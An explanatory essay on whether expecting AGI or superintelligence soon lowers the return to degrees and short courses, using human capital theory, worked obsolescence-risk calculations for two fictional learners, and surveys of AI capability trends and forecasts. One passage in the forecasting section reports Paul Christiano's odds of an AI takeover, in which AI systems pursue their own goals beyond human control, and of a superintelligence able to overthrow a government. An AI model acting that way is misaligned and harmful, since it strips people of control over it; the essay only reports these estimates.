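# Does expecting superintelligence soon change the value of learning new skills?

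## What is being decided when someone asks whether a skill is still worth learning?

Learning a skill takes time and money now and can bring in extra income for years afterwards. Economists treat it as an investment, like buying a machine, and a lot of advice about degrees and training does the same. That advice usually assumes that the skill will keep bringing in extra income for most of a working life. Artificial intelligence (AI) puts that assumption in doubt. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities, describes human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organizations. People who take that target seriously still have to decide whether to enroll in a degree or training program.

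Ruth and Daniel are fictional people who both suspect that AI may soon outdo them at most work. Ruth is eighteen and has a place on a four-year degree course. Daniel is thirty-five, earns $36,000 a year in a warehouse, and is thinking about a three-month course in machine maintenance. Daniel's figures are invented, but Ruth's come from data on typical American students.

### What learning costs and how to value what it brings

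Human capital means knowledge and abilities that raise what a person can produce or earn, treated as an asset that takes time and money to build. Gary Becker, who won a Nobel prize partly for developing the idea, explains in an Econlib encyclopedia entry that it is called human capital because people can't be separated from their knowledge and skills the way they can from their shares or their house. So someone who worries that AI will make their degree less valuable can't sell it to someone more hopeful, as an investor could sell a factory.

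Most of the cost of a college degree is the pay a student gives up while studying. In *Is College Still Worth It?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), Jaison Abel and Richard Deitz, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimate that the average student spends about $30,000 over four years on tuition, books and other direct costs, after grants. They leave out room and board because people have those expenses whether or not they study. The same student gives up about $150,000, the median pay of a high school graduate over the first four years of work. Lost pay is therefore five-sixths of the $180,000 total.

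Daniel's course has the same kinds of costs on a smaller scale. Suppose the fees are $4,000 and he has to stop work to attend. He then loses a quarter of a year's pay, $9,000, so the course costs him $13,000 in all. If he studied in the evenings instead, he would keep his wages but give up free time. If he values a free hour at $10, a 300-hour course would take $3,000 worth of free time on top of the fees.

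The income from a skill comes after the cost of learning it, and money received later is worth less than money in hand, which could earn interest in the meantime. The present value of future income is what it is worth today, after discounting for the delay. A sum *B* due in *t* years, at a discount rate *r*, has a present value of *B*/(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. At 5 percent, $1,000 due in ten years is worth $614 now. The value of a skill is the total present value of the income it brings in each year, minus the cost of learning it.

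Investors often calculate the rate of return, which is the discount rate at which the gains equal the costs. Abel and Deitz put it at 12.5 percent for the median college graduate in 2024, compared with a long-run return of about 8 percent for the stock market. Their figure is for people who finish, and allowing for the risk of dropping out would lower it by roughly one and a half percentage points. Their follow-up work suggests that a degree may not be worth its cost for at least a quarter of those who do graduate. So Ruth's prospects were good but not certain even before considering AI. The 12.5 percent also depends on a working life of more than forty years.

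No one can promise her forty years, so the natural starting point is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Say the course would raise Daniel's pay by $4,000 a year, and he sees a 70 percent chance that the skill will still pay in the fifth year. The expected gain for that year is 0.7 × $4,000, or $2,800. In practice he will get either $4,000 or nothing, and a man with debts may mind that risk more than the average suggests. A numerical model can use expected value to calculate how much a shorter future reduces the value of the whole investment.

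### Pay and the return to a skill

The return to a skill is how much more income a person has with it than they would have without it. In Abel and Deitz's figures, the median worker with a bachelor's degree earns about $80,000 a year and the median worker with only a high school diploma earns about $47,000. The return to the degree is the gap, a little over $32,000. Ruth's decision depends on that gap and hardly at all on the $80,000.

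People arguing about whether AI will make everyone rich or poor can easily forget that the financial value of Ruth's degree is the difference between what she would earn with it and without it. Suppose AI raised graduates' pay to $100,000 and everyone else's to $90,000. Ruth would earn more than a graduate does today, with or without a degree, but the degree would add only $10,000 a year. If pay instead fell to $50,000 for graduates and $10,000 for everyone else, she would be far worse off than today's graduates, but the degree would add $40,000 a year, more than it does now.

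The return to education depends partly on what people earn without it. In the years after the pandemic, the American college wage premium, the percentage by which graduates out-earn people with less schooling, fell noticeably even though graduates' pay rose. *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (Jayakumar, 2025) quotes a San Francisco Fed analysis that traces the fall to faster raises for high school graduates, with no slowdown for those with degrees. In an earlier period, finishing high school became more valuable partly because dropouts' pay fell. Becker reports that real wages for young dropouts fell by more than 25 percent from the early 1970s, while high school graduates pulled well ahead of them, though he thinks the 25 percent figure is too high because of how statisticians measured inflation.

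The premium has since fallen further. In an abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), José Azar, Mireia Gine and Javier Sanz-Espín find that their measure of it fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. This time, wage growth slowed most in occupations whose tasks generative AI can do, and graduates hold a disproportionate share of those jobs. They link only about 28 percent of the decline to this exposure and call the link noncausal. The blogger who posted the abstract does not believe AI is driving the change.

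A wage premium also doesn't account for what the degree costs. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium*, the premium in 2023 was slightly below its level in 2000, while a four-year degree cost 40 percent more, which would reduce the typical financial return. Abel and Deitz, who subtract grants and count forgone wages, find that the rate of return has stayed between 12 and 13 percent for three decades. Some of the public disagreement over whether college still pays comes from counting different costs.

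The US government has written into law a test for short courses like Daniel's, and it shows how easily people can measure the level of pay instead of the return. Since July 2026 federal grants have been available for job training that lasts at least 8 and less than 15 weeks. Education Week (2026) puts the grant at $4,310 for a course just under the upper limit, which might cover Daniel's fees but would not replace his lost wages. From 2030 a course's fees may not exceed its "value-added earnings". The U.S. Department of Education's *Trump Administration Implements Workforce Pell Grant Provisions* (2026) defines these as the median earnings of those who complete the course, after an adjustment, minus 150 percent of the federal poverty guideline for a single person. This formula ignores what the same people earned before. If Daniel and all his classmates made $36,000 both before and after the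 course, its value-added earnings would be well above zero even though its return was zero.

People who finish degrees might have earned more anyway, so the degree may not account for all of their extra earnings. Becker and the New York Fed economists Abel and Deitz think most of the gain remains after correcting for this. Abel and Deitz consider it an open question how much of the gain comes from what students learn and how much comes from the signal a diploma sends to employers.

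### AGI, superintelligence and the obsolescence date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions of both terms vary, so a forecast is of little use to Ruth until she knows which definition the forecaster used.

Genewein and colleagues, for instance, use "AGI" for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. AI could reach that level while the best tax lawyers, and all roofers, still earned money from their skills. Other definitions, including the one in OpenAI's charter, refer to economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this approach leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" of them means. The usual definition of superintelligence is the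 philosopher Nick Bostrom's, reproduced in *AI as IA* (2025). It describes, in short, a mind that thinks far better than any human in nearly every field people care about. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem.

Ruth and Daniel need to know a skill's obsolescence date, which is the date from which it no longer raises its holder's income. Each skill has its own date, which may come long before superintelligence or well after it.

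Taxi drivers once earned a living partly from knowing the local streets. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Neil Thompson of MIT says that with satellite navigation, this knowledge no longer set a driver apart, pay fell, and many more people became drivers. All of this happened without AGI. Because the job still existed, counting jobs would have been a poor way to tell when the skill lost its value.

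A skill can keep its value even when computers take over part of the work around it. Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over many of the tasks of bookkeepers and inventory clerks. Bookkeepers' real hourly pay rose by nearly 40 percent, though their numbers fell by a third. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent as their numbers more than doubled. Thompson and David Autor argue in *Expertise* that the outcome depends on whether the remaining tasks require more or less expertise than before.

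A skill can also remain valuable after a machine can do the same work, if only because the machine is expensive at first. Genewein and colleagues assume, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold each year. A job that takes $1 billion of computing today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. For some of that time, hiring a person would still be cheaper. Physical work may add a further delay. An AI that can diagnose a broken conveyor still needs a person or robot to fix it, and suitable robots may be scarce. Genewein and colleagues add that even a superintelligence would need people to direct it towards results that people want, though they do not show that this role would pay well or take much training.

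Someone who knew only when superintelligence would arrive could give both Ruth and Daniel bad advice. In a hypothetical timeline, superintelligence arrives in 2032, but routine translation stops paying in 2028, before Ruth could finish a degree in it, and Daniel's maintenance skills keep their value until 2040.

### The arrival of AI and the expectation of it

People in this debate tend to conflate the question of how AI will affect the return to skills once it arrives with the question of how expecting it should affect choices today. A firm answer to the first does not settle the second. Daniel could be certain that his skill will be worthless in 2040 and still take the course, since at $4,000 a year he would recover the $13,000 in a little over three years. Ruth might think early obsolescence unlikely and still hesitate, because she pays the whole cost before she earns any of it back.

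People can change their behavior well before an event they expect. Human capital theory predicts that people will invest less in an asset they expect to be short-lived. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, found this among people who learned before they had symptoms that they carried the Huntington disease mutation.

They can also be wrong. During the 1970s the American college premium fell from almost 60 percent to less than 50, and in 1976 the Harvard economist Richard Freeman published *The Overeducated American*. By Becker's account, the share of white high school graduates who started college dropped from 51 percent in 1970 to 46 percent in 1975. The premium then recovered, passing 65 percent in the 1980s and 75 percent by 1997. People who had skipped college because a degree seemed to be losing value missed decades in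 which it paid unusually well. One reversal is no evidence that the present decline will end the same way, but it does show how much people can lose by acting too soon.

Among people who expect powerful AI soon, four answers are common. Nikola Jurković, in *college life with short agi timelines*, makes a case for learning less, because if a career will last under ten years, each demanding course uses up whole percentage points of the remaining working time. Some students have left university altogether. Benjamin Todd, in 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, recommends learning different things, since AI lowers the value of the skills it has and raises the value of those it lacks. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by the blogger lennxa in *Why you should work much harder RIGHT NOW*, wants people to learn faster and start on AI skills at once. Others carry on as before because they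 think a world with superintelligence will turn out very well or very badly whatever they studied, so planning is useful only for more ordinary futures.

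## How much does a shorter future reduce the return to learning?

The argument for learning less when the future looks short predates current AI forecasts. In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1964) argued that, other things being equal, the rate of return on learning an activity is higher the longer the activity lasts. He found the same reasoning in a book he read to his children, which said that training a working elephant takes about ten years and nearly $5,000, but is worthwhile because elephants usually live for more than sixty years. He also noted that draftees have less reason than professional soldiers to acquire purely military skills.

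Becker also used the idea to explain why young people do most of the learning. They may have quicker minds and fewer family duties, but even without those advantages they would have more years to collect the return. Those extra years matter less when skills go out of date quickly. If a skill is useful for only two years, the return on it is the same at every age except the last two before retirement. So if AI will make a skill worthless in ten years, an eighteen-year-old has no more to gain from learning it than a thirty-five-year-old.

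A shorter future reduces the return to learning much more if it removes early years of extra pay than if it removes only late ones. Take a degree that costs $40,000 a year for four years, including lost pay, and then adds $30,000 a year to earnings, which are round numbers close to Ruth's. If the extra pay lasts forty years, the rate of return is just under 14 percent (compounded continuously, like the other rates below). Twenty years of extra pay would still give 13.2 percent, and ten years would give 9.4 percent. With five years, the degree loses money, because it costs $160,000 and brings in $150,000. Becker similarly observed that the return on an American college education would rise only slightly if people never retired. Ruth can therefore ignore most worries about what AI will do to her pay in her fifties and base her decision on the first ten or fifteen years after she graduates.

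Three years after Becker's book, Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, turned the argument into a model of a whole working life. A person divides each year between earning and learning until a final date *T*, which they know in advance. At time *t*, one more unit of human capital is worth

*a* × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*r*+δ)(*T*−*t*)</sup>) / (*r* + δ),

where *a* is the yearly pay for a unit, *r* is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which knowledge wears away. This value falls as *T* approaches and reaches zero at *T*. The person keeps learning until the next bit of knowledge costs as much as it is worth. In the model the first bits are cheap and later ones cost more, so some learning pays right up to the end. A shorter future is a reason to drop the most expensive learning first, and seldom a reason to stop altogether.

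### Subtracting college from a short career

Nikola Jurković applied the same logic to his own time at Harvard. He told Forbes that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, each year of college is "one year subtracted from your short career" (quoted in Landymore, *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*). At the time, he thought AGI was maybe four years away and full automation of the economy five or six.

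If those dates are right, the arithmetic supports him. Four years of study take up 9 percent of the forty-four years between starting college and retiring, but two-thirds of a six-year future. Ruth would pay $160,000 and earn a total of $60,000 in extra income over the remaining two years. Even without discounting, she needs five years and four months of higher pay to get her money back, so her skill would have to stay valuable for more than nine years after she enrolls.

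Jurković, though, measured the return in useful AI safety research rather than income. He wanted to do as much of it as possible before AGI arrived, so he chose courses that left him time for it. In *college life with short agi timelines* he describes avoiding almost every course with heavy problem sets and designing his own major, which he estimates saved him hundreds of hours. He now thinks he overcorrected a bit, because his work needs more statistics than he learned. He also advises friends against leaving college without a full-time role to go to. Someone who would otherwise spend the year at home looking for a job gives up little by studying.

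### Why the risk acts like extra interest

Ruth doesn't know that her skill will pay for exactly six years, or nine. It is more realistic to assume that it might stop paying in any year. The obsolescence risk, λ, is the yearly rate at which skills that still pay stop paying. Including it in the value of a skill takes four steps.

The first is ordinary discounting. With continuous compounding, a dollar due in *t* years is worth *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> today. This is almost the same as dividing by (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>, and it simplifies the later steps.

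The return to learning also depends on the chance that the skill still has any value. If the risk of losing that value is constant at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it lasts *t* years is *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. At a rate of 10 percent a year, that chance is about 90 percent after one year and 37 percent after ten.

The expected value today of a gain *g* in year *t* is *g* × *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> × *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, which equals *g* × *e*<sup>−(*r*+λ)*t*</sup>.

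Finally, adding up the gains from year *S*, when the extra pay begins, to year *T*, when the person retires, gives

*g* × (*e*<sup>−(*r*+λ)*S*</sup> − *e*<sup>−(*r*+λ)*T*</sup>) / (*r* + λ).

Only the sum of the two rates matters, so a 10 percent yearly risk of obsolescence has the same effect as ten extra percentage points of interest. At 3 percent interest, $1,000 due in ten years is worth $741 today if it is guaranteed. With a 10 percent yearly risk of losing it, it is worth $273, the same as a guaranteed $1,000 at 13 percent interest.

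Ben-Porath made the same point about δ, writing that deterioration has "exactly the same effect as the rate of interest". In his model, knowledge wears away gradually, while λ describes a sudden loss, but on average the two reduce income by the same amount. Kalemli-Ozcan, Ryder and Weil apply the same mathematics to the risk of death in *Mortality Decline, Human Capital Investment, and Economic Growth*. They give everyone a constant yearly chance ρ of dying and find that people should stay in school until the return on a little more schooling falls to *r* + ρ. In the simplest version of their model, doubling *r* + ρ halves the time people spend in school.

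Obsolescence affects a student differently than death does. In the model of Kalemli-Ozcan and colleagues, lenders charge extra interest and forgive the loan if the borrower dies. If Ruth's degree stopped raising her earnings, she would still owe her lender, but she would also be alive and able to earn what she could have earned without the degree.

### What the risk does to a four-year degree

Ruth's expected cost also depends on when her skill becomes obsolete. If that happened in her second year of college, she could leave and avoid paying for the third and fourth. Assuming she would, her expected cost is given by the same formula, with $40,000 in place of the gain, running from year 0 to year 4. The extra $30,000 runs from year 4 to year 44. With interest at 3 percent after inflation, the results are as follows.

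| Obsolescence risk per year | Median obsolescence date | Expected cost | Expected gain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | $151,000 | $620,000 | +$469,000 |
| 5% | 13.9 years | $137,000 | $261,000 | +$124,000 |
| 10% | 6.9 years | $125,000 | $136,000 | +$12,000 |
| 20% | 3.5 years | $105,000 | $52,000 | −$53,000 |

(Rounding explains why the 10 percent row does not quite add up.)

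The first few percentage points of risk cause most of the loss in the degree's value. Raising the annual risk from zero to 5 percent lowers that value by $345,000, while raising it from 10 to 20 percent lowers it by only about $65,000, because by then little value is left to lose. The degree breaks even at an annual risk of about 11 percent.

The degree's rate of return is just under 14 percent, and the risk acts like interest, so the degree pays as long as interest and risk together come to less than that. At 3 percent interest, the degree pays if the risk is below about 11 percent. For a student who has to borrow at 7 percent above inflation, the limit is about 7 percent.

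The same shortcut works with real estimates. Abel and Deitz estimate a 12.5 percent return for the median graduate, which is 11.8 percent when compounded continuously. A student with that return can tolerate an obsolescence risk of nearly 9 percent. After Abel and Deitz allow for the chance of dropping out, the figure is a little over 7 percent. Many students can therefore tolerate less risk than Ruth can in the round-number example.

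The result also depends heavily on her being willing to leave once her skill becomes obsolete. If she stayed until graduation, perhaps because nobody could tell at the time that the skill was obsolete, her expected cost would go back up to $151,000. At a risk of 10 percent, the small gain of $12,000 would become a loss of $14,000, and the break-even risk would fall to about 9 percent.

### Why a median date is not enough

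Forecasts about AI often give a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Jurković's median for AGI, in a November 2026 update to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, is around the end of 2027. Someone who accepted that date and believed AGI would immediately end the value of a degree would still not know whether to enroll, because people with the same median can disagree widely about the later years, when a degree earns most of its return.

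Suppose first that Ruth knows the obsolescence date for certain. She pays for four years and then collects $30,000 a year until that date. At 3 percent interest, the degree breaks even if the date is 10.2 years away, a little over six years after she graduates.

Now suppose she faces a constant risk of obsolescence instead. The degree breaks even at a risk of 11 percent a year, which puts the median obsolescence date only 6.3 years away. If she knew her skill would last exactly 6.3 years, she would lose about $91,000 by enrolling. With a constant risk, she breaks even on average because the skill has a one in nine chance of lasting twenty years or more. There is also a 35 percent chance that it becomes obsolete before she graduates, in which case she avoids some of the cost.

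If the risk is small today and grows later, as some forecasters think, the result is closer to the case of a known date. Suppose Ruth's skill is completely safe for five years and then faces a risk of 20 percent a year. The median date is about eight and a half years away, later than in the constant-risk case, but the degree loses about $12,000 because she spends most of the safe period studying and her skill is unlikely to last long after that period ends.

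She may also be unsure what the risk is. Suppose she thinks two cases are equally likely. In one, AI never affects the value of her degree and λ is zero. In the other, λ is 20 percent. The degree's expected net value is the average of its net values in the two cases, $469,000 and −$53,000, or about $208,000. Averaging the two risks first and using a λ of 10 percent would wrongly give $12,000.

The averages differ so much because the first story becomes more likely the longer her skill keeps paying. If it still pays after ten years, that is strong evidence for the first story, raising its probability from 50 to 88 percent. The average risk from then on is only about 2.4 percent a year. Using 10 percent throughout would overstate the risk in later years, because her skill will probably last that long only if the first story is true.

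Assuming zero risk for forty-four years is extreme, and a less extreme assumption gives a smaller effect in the same direction. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* considers rewards that may disappear at an unknown rate. It weights each possible rate by its probability, and cites Sozou as showing that this can produce hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly later. In one such case, the chance that a skill still pays after *t* years is 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* is the average annual risk at the start. With *k* at 10 percent, the skill has a 20 percent chance of still paying after forty years, compared with under 2 percent if the risk stays constant at 10 percent. Under the hyperbolic pattern, Ruth's degree is worth about $110,000 more than it costs.

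If the bad story has a risk of 20 percent and the good story has none, a 10 percent chance of the good story is enough for the degree to break even. Her median obsolescence date would then be only about four years away, around the time she graduates. The same degree can therefore break even with a median of ten, six or four years, depending on how likely she thinks earlier and later dates are.

That makes it important to know what a forecast leaves out. Jurković's date assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A reader using it to decide about college has to account for the chance of a slowdown, which would give a degree time to pay off. His definition of AGI, an AI able to do 95 percent of the remote work that existed in 2022, also leaves out work that people have to do in person, such as Daniel's repairs.

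The degree is still a risky investment. At the break-even risk of 11 percent, Ruth has about two chances in three of losing money, because the skill will probably fail within ten years. With her two equally likely stories, the average result is a gain of $208,000, but she has a 44 percent chance of a loss. A student with wealthy parents might gladly accept those odds, while one living on borrowed money might reasonably refuse them.

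### When part of the gain survives

So far we have assumed that a skill earns its full return until it becomes obsolete and nothing afterward. But a degree may well keep some of its value. A translation graduate who can no longer get paid for translating might still write and edit well enough to earn more than she would have without the degree.

If a fraction *f* of the gain survives, the expected gain in year *t*, before discounting, is *g* × (*f* + (1 − *f*)*e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>). The surviving part is discounted only for interest, and the rest is discounted for both interest and risk.

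Suppose a quarter of Ruth's $30,000 annual gain survives, and she finishes the degree whatever happens. At an obsolescence risk of 20 percent, the surviving part is worth $155,000 today and the part at risk $39,000, against a cost of $151,000, so her loss of $53,000 becomes a gain of about $43,000. At that risk, the degree breaks even if about 17 percent of the annual gain survives, or $5,200 a year. If just over 24 percent were sure to survive, the degree would pay even if the rest disappeared on her first day of college.

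Even a small surviving part is worth a lot here because the calculation assumes it lasts for forty years and Ruth discounts it at only 3 percent. But an AI that can do all the work people do might wipe out the $7,500 a year too, a few years after the rest. A cautious student could assume that the surviving part also has some risk of disappearing, though a lower one than the rest. If that risk were 5 percent a year, a surviving quarter would be worth $65,000 instead of $155,000, and the degree would again lose money if Ruth finished it whatever happened.

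### Which kinds of learning are most exposed

A short course can be a good investment even when the risk of obsolescence is high enough to make a degree a bad one. Suppose a three-month course costs $10,000, the same per year of study as the degree, and raises pay by $5,000 a year for the next forty years. Each dollar spent on it then raises yearly pay by about two and a half times as much as a dollar spent on the degree. Using the same formula and 3 percent interest, the course is worth about $106,000 more than it costs if there is no obsolescence risk, $27,000 more if the risk is 10 percent a year and $11,000 more if it is 20 percent. The course breaks even at a risk of about 44 percent a year, which puts the median obsolescence date just over a year and a half away. If the date is known, the skill has to last about two years after the course ends to break even.

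Daniel's course costs more ($13,000) and adds less to his income ($4,000 a year), so his break-even risk is about 27 percent. If he studied in the evenings for six months, at a cost of $7,000 in fees and free time, his break-even risk would rise to 47 percent. His extra income would start three months later, but he would have $6,000 less to earn back. For someone worried about a short future, a lower cost can be worth a modest delay.

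Longer training makes a skill a riskier investment, even when the reward grows in proportion. If Ruth's degree took eight years instead of four, at the same cost per year, and raised her pay by $60,000 instead of $30,000, her break-even risk would fall from 11 percent to a little over 8. She would have to wait twice as long before the skill earned anything, and at a risk of 8 percent a year, there is almost an even chance that it would be obsolete by then. If AI were no threat, she might see the longer degree as simply a bigger version of the same investment.

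Some careers also make people wait for higher pay after they qualify. If Ruth spent her first four years after college in a junior job that paid no more than she could have earned without the degree, and only then began to receive the extra $30,000, the break-even risk would drop to 7 percent. Two degrees with the same fees and the same pay at forty can therefore have very different expected returns for someone who expects powerful AI soon. Becker also pointed out that the longer people wait to be paid for what they learn, the less anyone can know about what conditions will be like when they are paid.

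The same reasoning favors finishing for a student who is close to the end of her degree. Suppose Ruth has completed three years and will get the extra $30,000 only if she completes the fourth. She has spent the money for the first three years whether she stays or leaves, so she only has to decide whether the last year is worth $40,000. The break-even obsolescence risk for that year is about 53 percent. She could therefore have good reason to finish at twenty-one even under a forecast that should have stopped her from enrolling at eighteen.

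## How soon might a skill stop paying, and how sure can anyone be?

Nobody publishes an obsolescence risk for Ruth's degree, so she has to estimate it herself. For AI to end the financial return to a skill, it has to be able to do the work, employers have to use it, and the extra pay for the skill has to disappear. There is a lot of evidence about what AI can do, less about how employers use it, and very little that links a fall in anyone's pay to AI.

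### What AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Another year at that pace would take it to 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks.

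The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour model anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The early part of METR's curve therefore overstates how fast models were improving, though current models are well past that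 stretch.

A bigger problem for Ruth is that most jobs are unlike the tests. The research group Epoch AI found that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and so train a model on millions of them. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

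The gap looks wider still in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google have released about tasks their own staff give to AI. By his figures, the tasks on which models succeed 80 percent of the time are about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the benchmark trend implies almost 27 hours. The 27-hour figure is Naam's own extrapolation from a different index. When he compares the same models on both measures, the benchmark tasks are 33 to 41 times as long as the workplace tasks, rather than well over a hundred times. Some of the tasks that staff hand over may also be impossible for anyone, whereas METR mostly uses tasks that people have finished. Even so, a model that can do 27 hours of well-specified programming may be far from able to replace a colleague for that long.

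### When forecasters expect AGI

Specialists in the largest recent survey gave distant dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 poll on when anyone will be able to buy an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must do this on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039 and three in four by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, said 2047.

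The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects even more capable AI, and expects it more than twenty years sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. Different definitions can't explain the disagreement, because the group with the earlier date is forecasting the more capable AI.

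Lifland and colleagues moved their dates sharply in under three months, and the biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists answered months before the assessment came out, and some of them may now give earlier dates.

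Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his odds as 10 percent within one year and close to 50 percent within three, if the AI companies take no proactive steps. Ruth can't read that as a median date for AGI, because AI could make her degree worthless without taking over, and the companies might act. A closer match to an AGI forecast is the one in three chance he gives, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within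 a year if nothing slows progress.

People who work at AI companies also expect more from AI than the public does. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) found that 91 percent of the staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differ mainly about how long progress will continue. Staff see unreleased models, but they also chose to work at a company whose value depends on rapid progress. Even if AI makes a great discovery in chemistry, most chemists' skills may still earn money for a while.

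In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. He thinks companies avoid the difficulty by assuming that their models will work out how to improve themselves. If he is right, the early dates are badly wrong. But he offers no date of his own, and Ruth's degree could lose its value to something well short of superintelligence. A stall in language models would not stop self-driving cars or programs that study proteins, which, as Newport himself points out, owe little to such models.

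### How good past forecasts have been

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares eighteen months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

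Todd also found that forecasters underestimated test scores and AI company revenue, but most were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output so far. Ruth cares about jobs and pay, where their forecasts were much more accurate, so she shouldn't bring every forecast forward. Their errors imply that the gap between what AI can do and what it has done to jobs is wider than they expected.

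Bold predictions about work have often come too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as failures the forecasts that radiologists would soon be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by August came true. The site is anonymous and picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its score is weak evidence about careful forecasters. Still, a medical student who believed the radiology forecast could have needlessly given up a well-paid specialty.

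Revisions to forecasts can also overshoot. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. By March the newest model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from 5, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her prediction much too conservative. The statistical range for the 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR's best figure for a public model, on a harder set of tasks, was 27 hours, close to her original prediction.

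### What employers have done with it

AI has to produce finished work before it can replace anyone, and in software, finished work has increased much less than coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose study MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not keep pace with releases. One likely reason is that someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find customers. We can't infer from these findings whether companies will need fewer programmers, because cheaper software might lead them to order more of it.

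According to Todd, AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks across the economy at the end of 2025, which was still low but above the 4 percent most forecasters had expected. An assisted worker may also be more productive and better paid, so a rise in that share could be good or bad for Ruth.

Office jobs have become scarcer, though the reason is in dispute. In a November 2026 report that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US count 1.5 million fewer American white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

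The report names AI as a possible cause, but the gap between the trend and the actual total doesn't show what caused it. Companies hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022, and interest rates then rose sharply. Either could have held down office hiring after April 2023, even if AI had no effect. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued.

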